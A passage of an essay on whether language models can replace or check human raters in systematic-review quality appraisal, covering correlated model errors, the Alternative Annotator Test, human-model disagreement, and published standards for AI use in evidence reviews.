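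*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent raters. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.2. However many models with that correlation Kohli added, the total could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine gave the same answer they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent raters of the same ability would have been right almost always.

The same thing happens with harder questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

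Woelfle's results suggest the problem extends to appraising evidence. The team ran five models, four of them twice, to get nine ratings of each PRISMA item. All nine ratings agreed on only 26% of items, and 12% of those unanimous ratings were wrong.

Better models may not remove the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to agree with each other when both were wrong. Such models make fewer errors, but checking one against another is less likely to reveal the errors that remain.

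### A test for replacing one rater

A better way to justify replacing human raters with a model is to compare the model with each rater on the same items. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test, which needs at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

Suppose Anna, Ben and a third rater, Clara, each rate the risk of bias in 100 trials. The researchers first set Anna aside. For each trial, they count how many of the other two raters Anna matches and how many the model matches. Whichever of the two matches more raters gets a point, and both get a point if they tie.

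The model beats Anna if its share of the points is significantly higher than her share minus a margin. The margin allows for the lower cost of using a model. The researchers repeat this for Ben and Clara and correct for making three comparisons. The model passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Calderon and colleagues used a margin of 0.2 when the human raters were experts. Suppose that in 100 trials the model gets a point in 80 and Anna in 88, which means that Anna did better in 20 trials and the model in 12. The gap of 0.08 is significantly smaller than 0.2 (p = 0.02), so the model counts as beating Anna. If it gets the same results against Ben and Clara, it passes, although it did worse than all three. With a margin of 0.1, it would fail. Passing can therefore mean that a model is not much worse than an expert, which may be good enough for some purposes.

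The test also can't detect mistakes that the raters share. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical ratings, a model gets a perfect score by always giving the raters' majority answer. If Anna, Ben and Clara all accept "sealed envelopes" as proof of concealment, a model that correctly asks for more detail loses points.

In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) extended the method to data in which different people rated different items. They repeatedly draw three human ratings for each item, replace one with the model's, and check how much disagreement among the three increases. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement by at most 10%.

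Of 201 combinations of a model and a data set, 35% passed when the models reasoned step by step. The share rose to 47% when Omar and colleagues counted each model's best prompt, but that figure is too favourable because they chose the prompts after seeing the results. One data set, of labelled photographs, had correct answers. On that data set, 9 combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and 8 of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

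Neither paper tried its test on evidence ratings, and low human agreement would be a serious obstacle. Omar and colleagues advise against using their test when human agreement is below 0.2, because random answers can pass. Three raters form three pairs, and replacing one rater with random answers leaves only one pair with agreement beyond chance. Agreement of *A* therefore falls to about *A*/3, a drop of 2*A*/3, while the test allows a drop of up to 0.1 × (1 − *A*). In a large sample, random answers pass if *A* is below about 0.13. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, they began to pass when *A* was below 0.1.

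Minozzi's lower figure of 0.16 is below the recommended minimum, and kappa was only 0.04 for deviations from the intended treatments. Replacing a trained reviewer's ratings with random ones would reduce that 0.04 to about 0.01. This drop is well within the permitted 0.096, so random ratings could pass the test.

The test would be usable if human agreement were 0.42, as the later team found. Three people rating 100 trials at that team's 41 minutes per trial would need about 205 hours in total, which an organization such as Cochrane could spare but most review teams could not. Testers should check each domain separately, because a model may pass on randomization and fail on missing data. Passing would show only that the model can replace one person on an otherwise human panel, not the whole panel, since nobody would then be left to expose its mistakes.

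### When a person overrules a model

If people's ratings are unreliable, a person who overrules a model may be wrong. Suppose a person and a model each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, with independent errors. When they disagree, each is right half the time, so always siding with the person is no more accurate than always siding with the model.

Woelfle's study gives more reason to trust the human rater. One rater and Claude 2 disagreed on 1,054 PRISMA items, and the human consensus supported the rater on 76% of them and Claude 2 on 22%. But the rater had helped to form that consensus. Claude 2 was also right on only 70% of items overall, and a more accurate model would be right in more of these disagreements.

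Human oversight is therefore more useful if the person records why they changed a rating. To check the new rating, a third person needs the passage from the report, the rule and the reason the rule leads to that rating. In the disputes over "sealed" envelopes in the GUIDE study and "pre-labelled" ones in the GEPA tests, anyone with the quotation and a list of the required safeguards could see that the objection was reasonable, whether a person or a model made it.

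Quotations are not always enough to check a model's rating. Woelfle's team asked for one to three quotations per item but typically got only about one for every two PRISMA items. The models' quotations were nearly always accurate, but an accurate quotation can still fail to support a rating, as "sealed" did. When a rating depends on something missing from the report, the record should show where the rater looked.

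Some disputes come from a choice the rules leave open, such as Anna's threshold for the inhaler, and the record should state that choice. If two people still disagree, the record should keep both ratings.

A model can answer RoB 2's signalling questions and code can apply the rules to its answers, which produces much of this record automatically. Even the best model Huang and colleagues tested often departed from their version of the rules, which is a good reason to use code for that step. If the code is correct, any remaining error must be in an answer or in the rule itself, so a reviewer can look there. The reviewer should still be able to override the rule, as RoB 2 allows.

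### A model as the second rater

Woelfle's team also tested having a person and a model rate every item separately. If they agree, their rating stands; otherwise, the item goes to a second person.

| Tool and model | First rater alone | Model alone | Ratings on which they agreed | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISMA, Claude 2 | 89% right | 70% right | 96% right | 35% |
| PRISMA, GPT-4 | 89% right | 69% right | 89% right | 25% |
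| AMSTAR, Claude 3 Opus | 89% right | 74% right | 95% right | 30% |
| PRECIS-2, GPT-3.5 | 75% right | 55% right | 86% right | 71% |
| PRECIS-2, GPT-4 | 75% right | 38% right | 80% right | 76% |

Claude 2 and GPT-4 were almost equally accurate on PRISMA, but Claude 2 was a much better check on the first rater. The rater made 338 errors. Claude 2 gave the same wrong answer on 87 of them, so the arrangement would have sent the other 251, about three quarters, to the second person. GPT-4 gave the same wrong answer as the rater on 239 items, even though it rated three fewer reviews. Its agreement was useless as a check, because the ratings it agreed with were no more accurate than the rater's ratings overall.

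The paper doesn't explain why GPT-4 repeated so many of the rater's mistakes, but the comparison shows that a model's accuracy is a poor guide to its value as a second rater. Claude 2 was right about 70% of the time whether or not the human rater was, as one would expect if their errors were independent. Before relying on a model, review teams could use a sample of ratings to calculate how often it is right when a human rater is right and when the rater is wrong. This check would miss mistakes that both people made, because those would be part of the consensus.

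The arrangement helps least with PRECIS-2, a tool for rating how closely a trial resembles ordinary medical care. People need the help most there, since the two human raters agreed on only 57% of the items. But the first rater and the model disagreed so often that the second person would still have had to rate about three quarters of them. Even on PRISMA, where the second person could skip 65% of the items, the share of time saved may be smaller, because they may still have to read most of the paper.

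### Disagreement as a signal

People can also use disagreement to find badly written questions. Van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, had five language models apply a 21-item checklist to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder and compared their answers with a human expert's. One item asked whether a paper reported the size of each group of patients for *all* the statistical models the investigators had tried. The language models often answered "yes" after finding the sizes for only one or two. The team split the item in two, with one question about the final statistical model and another about all of them.

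After the revision, Fleiss' kappa across the five models and the expert rose from 0.41 to 0.60. Some of that rise came from removing four troublesome items, including one on which the models were right only about 10% of the time. The team had also converted the expert's old answers to fit the new questions. In ten of the 15 pairs of raters, both raters are models, so the kappa mostly measures agreement between models.

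GPT-5 mini's kappa with the expert is more relevant, and it rose from 0.52 to 0.73. But the correlation between its ranking of the studies and the expert's fell from 0.63 to 0.41. Each study had only one set of human ratings, so we can't tell whether the new wording would help people agree with each other. It probably would, since anyone could misread the old question about group sizes.

GUIDE involves a specialist when its two models disagree, whether in finding studies, selecting them, extracting the data or grading the evidence. In the eye-care test by Lin and colleagues, the models disagreed about 22 articles at the last stage of selection, and after expert review 21 of those decisions matched NICE's. Yet about 15% of the studies GUIDE finally included were not among NICE's, so the models must have agreed on nearly all of those mistakes.

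Missing numbers caused the same problem. The system flagged only mismatches, so it raised no alert when the models left out a result. These omissions affected 2% of the data in the eye-care test and 19% in the test on four other specialties. A simple extra check, such as a list of expected outcomes for each study, would probably catch many of them.

Disagreement between the models did at least direct the experts to difficult judgments. When GUIDE updated the recommendation on lenses for cataract surgery, the models disagreed about missing data in 7 of 27 studies, but only once about randomization and blinding. The experts should also check a random sample of the ratings on which the models agree, since that is the only way to estimate how many shared errors remain.

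### Time saved and mistakes missed

Lin and colleagues report that the cataract update took 192 minutes with GUIDE, including 65 minutes of experts' time, while a separate team without GUIDE took 23 days. That team spent 138 hours selecting studies, extracting data and assessing quality. The quality assessment took 8 of those hours, compared with about 25 minutes of experts' time with GUIDE.

The comparison covers one question and two different teams, and the 23 days include three days of committee meetings, which GUIDE replaced with a panel of simulated members and two real specialists. Fifteen outside specialists rated the two recommendations almost equally, at 3.73 and 3.87 out of 5, but so few raters can't rule out a meaningful difference. Still, the difference in time is so large that a fairer test would probably also find much of it.

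A reviewer can also save time by accepting the model's mistakes. In *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two clinicians checked a small model's ratings on 161 items from 24 trials, using Cochrane's original tool. They saw the model's rating, a quotation and an explanation before making their own decision.

| | Right before checking | Errors corrected | Errors left | Right after checking |
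|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician 1 | 119 of 161 (74%) | 13 | 29 | 132 (82%) |
| Clinician 2 | 118 of 161 (73%) | 18 | 25 | 136 (84%) |

Checking helped, since neither clinician changed a correct rating to a wrong one. But one clinician left 69% of the model's errors in place, and the other left 58%. The model wasn't much more accurate than always answering "low", which would have been right on 68% of items.

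The clinicians may have trusted the model too much, or they may have made the same judgments on their own. Li and colleagues did not have them rate any items without the model, so their results don't show which. Some of the remaining errors may be differences of opinion, or may have arisen because the reference raters had access to trial protocols and registries.

A randomized trial could separate the explanations. Researchers would randomly assign trial reports to be rated with or without the model's answer shown, and plant some known errors among the answers. If reviewers missed planted errors more often when they saw the model's answer, they would be relying on it too much. None of the studies discussed here did this. Until someone does, having reviewers record their own rating first, as in Woelfle's arrangement, is safer, although it saves less time.

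### Rules for using AI in reviews

In 2025, four organizations that set standards for systematic reviews (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) adopted a joint position on AI. Under it, reviewers remain responsible for their reviews, including the decision to use AI. They should use it with human oversight, make sure it doesn't undermine the review's trustworthiness, and openly report any use in which it makes or suggests judgments.

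This settles who is responsible for an error, but "human oversight" could mean either a second rater who works independently or a clinician who approves the model's rating. The results above suggest that these are very different safeguards. The requirement would be more useful if reviewers reported how many of the model's ratings they checked, whether they had seen its answer first, and how many they changed.

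Published tests give reviewers little help in choosing a trustworthy model. In *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues examined 229 studies, published up to December 2025, that tested models on 440 review tasks. The investigators reported for only one task that they had locked the test set before adjusting their prompts. Without that precaution, they can keep changing a prompt until it does well on the test items, and the accuracy they report will overstate how well it does on new ones. Some teams may have taken the precaution without reporting it.

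The same studies claimed that the model was ready for practical use in nearly half of the tasks, almost always with qualifications. Lai and colleagues also found that investigators often left out details of the model and the study plan. Without those details, another team would struggle to repeat the test or to tell whether the result applies to the model it wants to use.

### Other tasks that people supervise

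The same reasoning applies wherever people judge a model's work and nobody can look up the right answer. For example, developers often ask people which of two outputs they prefer, and use the answers to train or compare models. In most of Omar's data sets of this kind, human agreement was below 0.2. It was 0.12 for images, 0.04 for videos and 0.01 for synthetic speech. Passing a replacement test on such data shows very little about a model, because the people it is compared with barely agree with each other.

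High human agreement doesn't guarantee that a model can replace people, either. On a data set about loneliness, human agreement was 0.90, but every model failed Omar's test. Researchers have to measure both how well people agree and whether the model passes.

When disagreement reflects differences in values, the majority may be the wrong standard. A model can pass Omar's test by following only the larger of two groups. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test within each group if the model is supposed to represent both. For evidence ratings, grouping raters by the threshold they use would make more sense. Researchers could then compare a model given Ben's threshold with people who share it.

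Correlated errors matter even more when models supervise other models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models used as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. A supervisor that shares the mistakes of the model it checks will approve them, as GPT-4 did when it confirmed most of the human rater's errors on PRISMA.

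The problem is much smaller where someone can check the answer independently. If a model writes a proof in a formal language, a proof checker can verify each step, even if mathematicians disagree about whether the proof looks convincing. A program can also check the lookup and arithmetic in evidence grading, so reviewers can spend their time on judgments that no program can settle, such as whether patients left a trial because they were getting worse.
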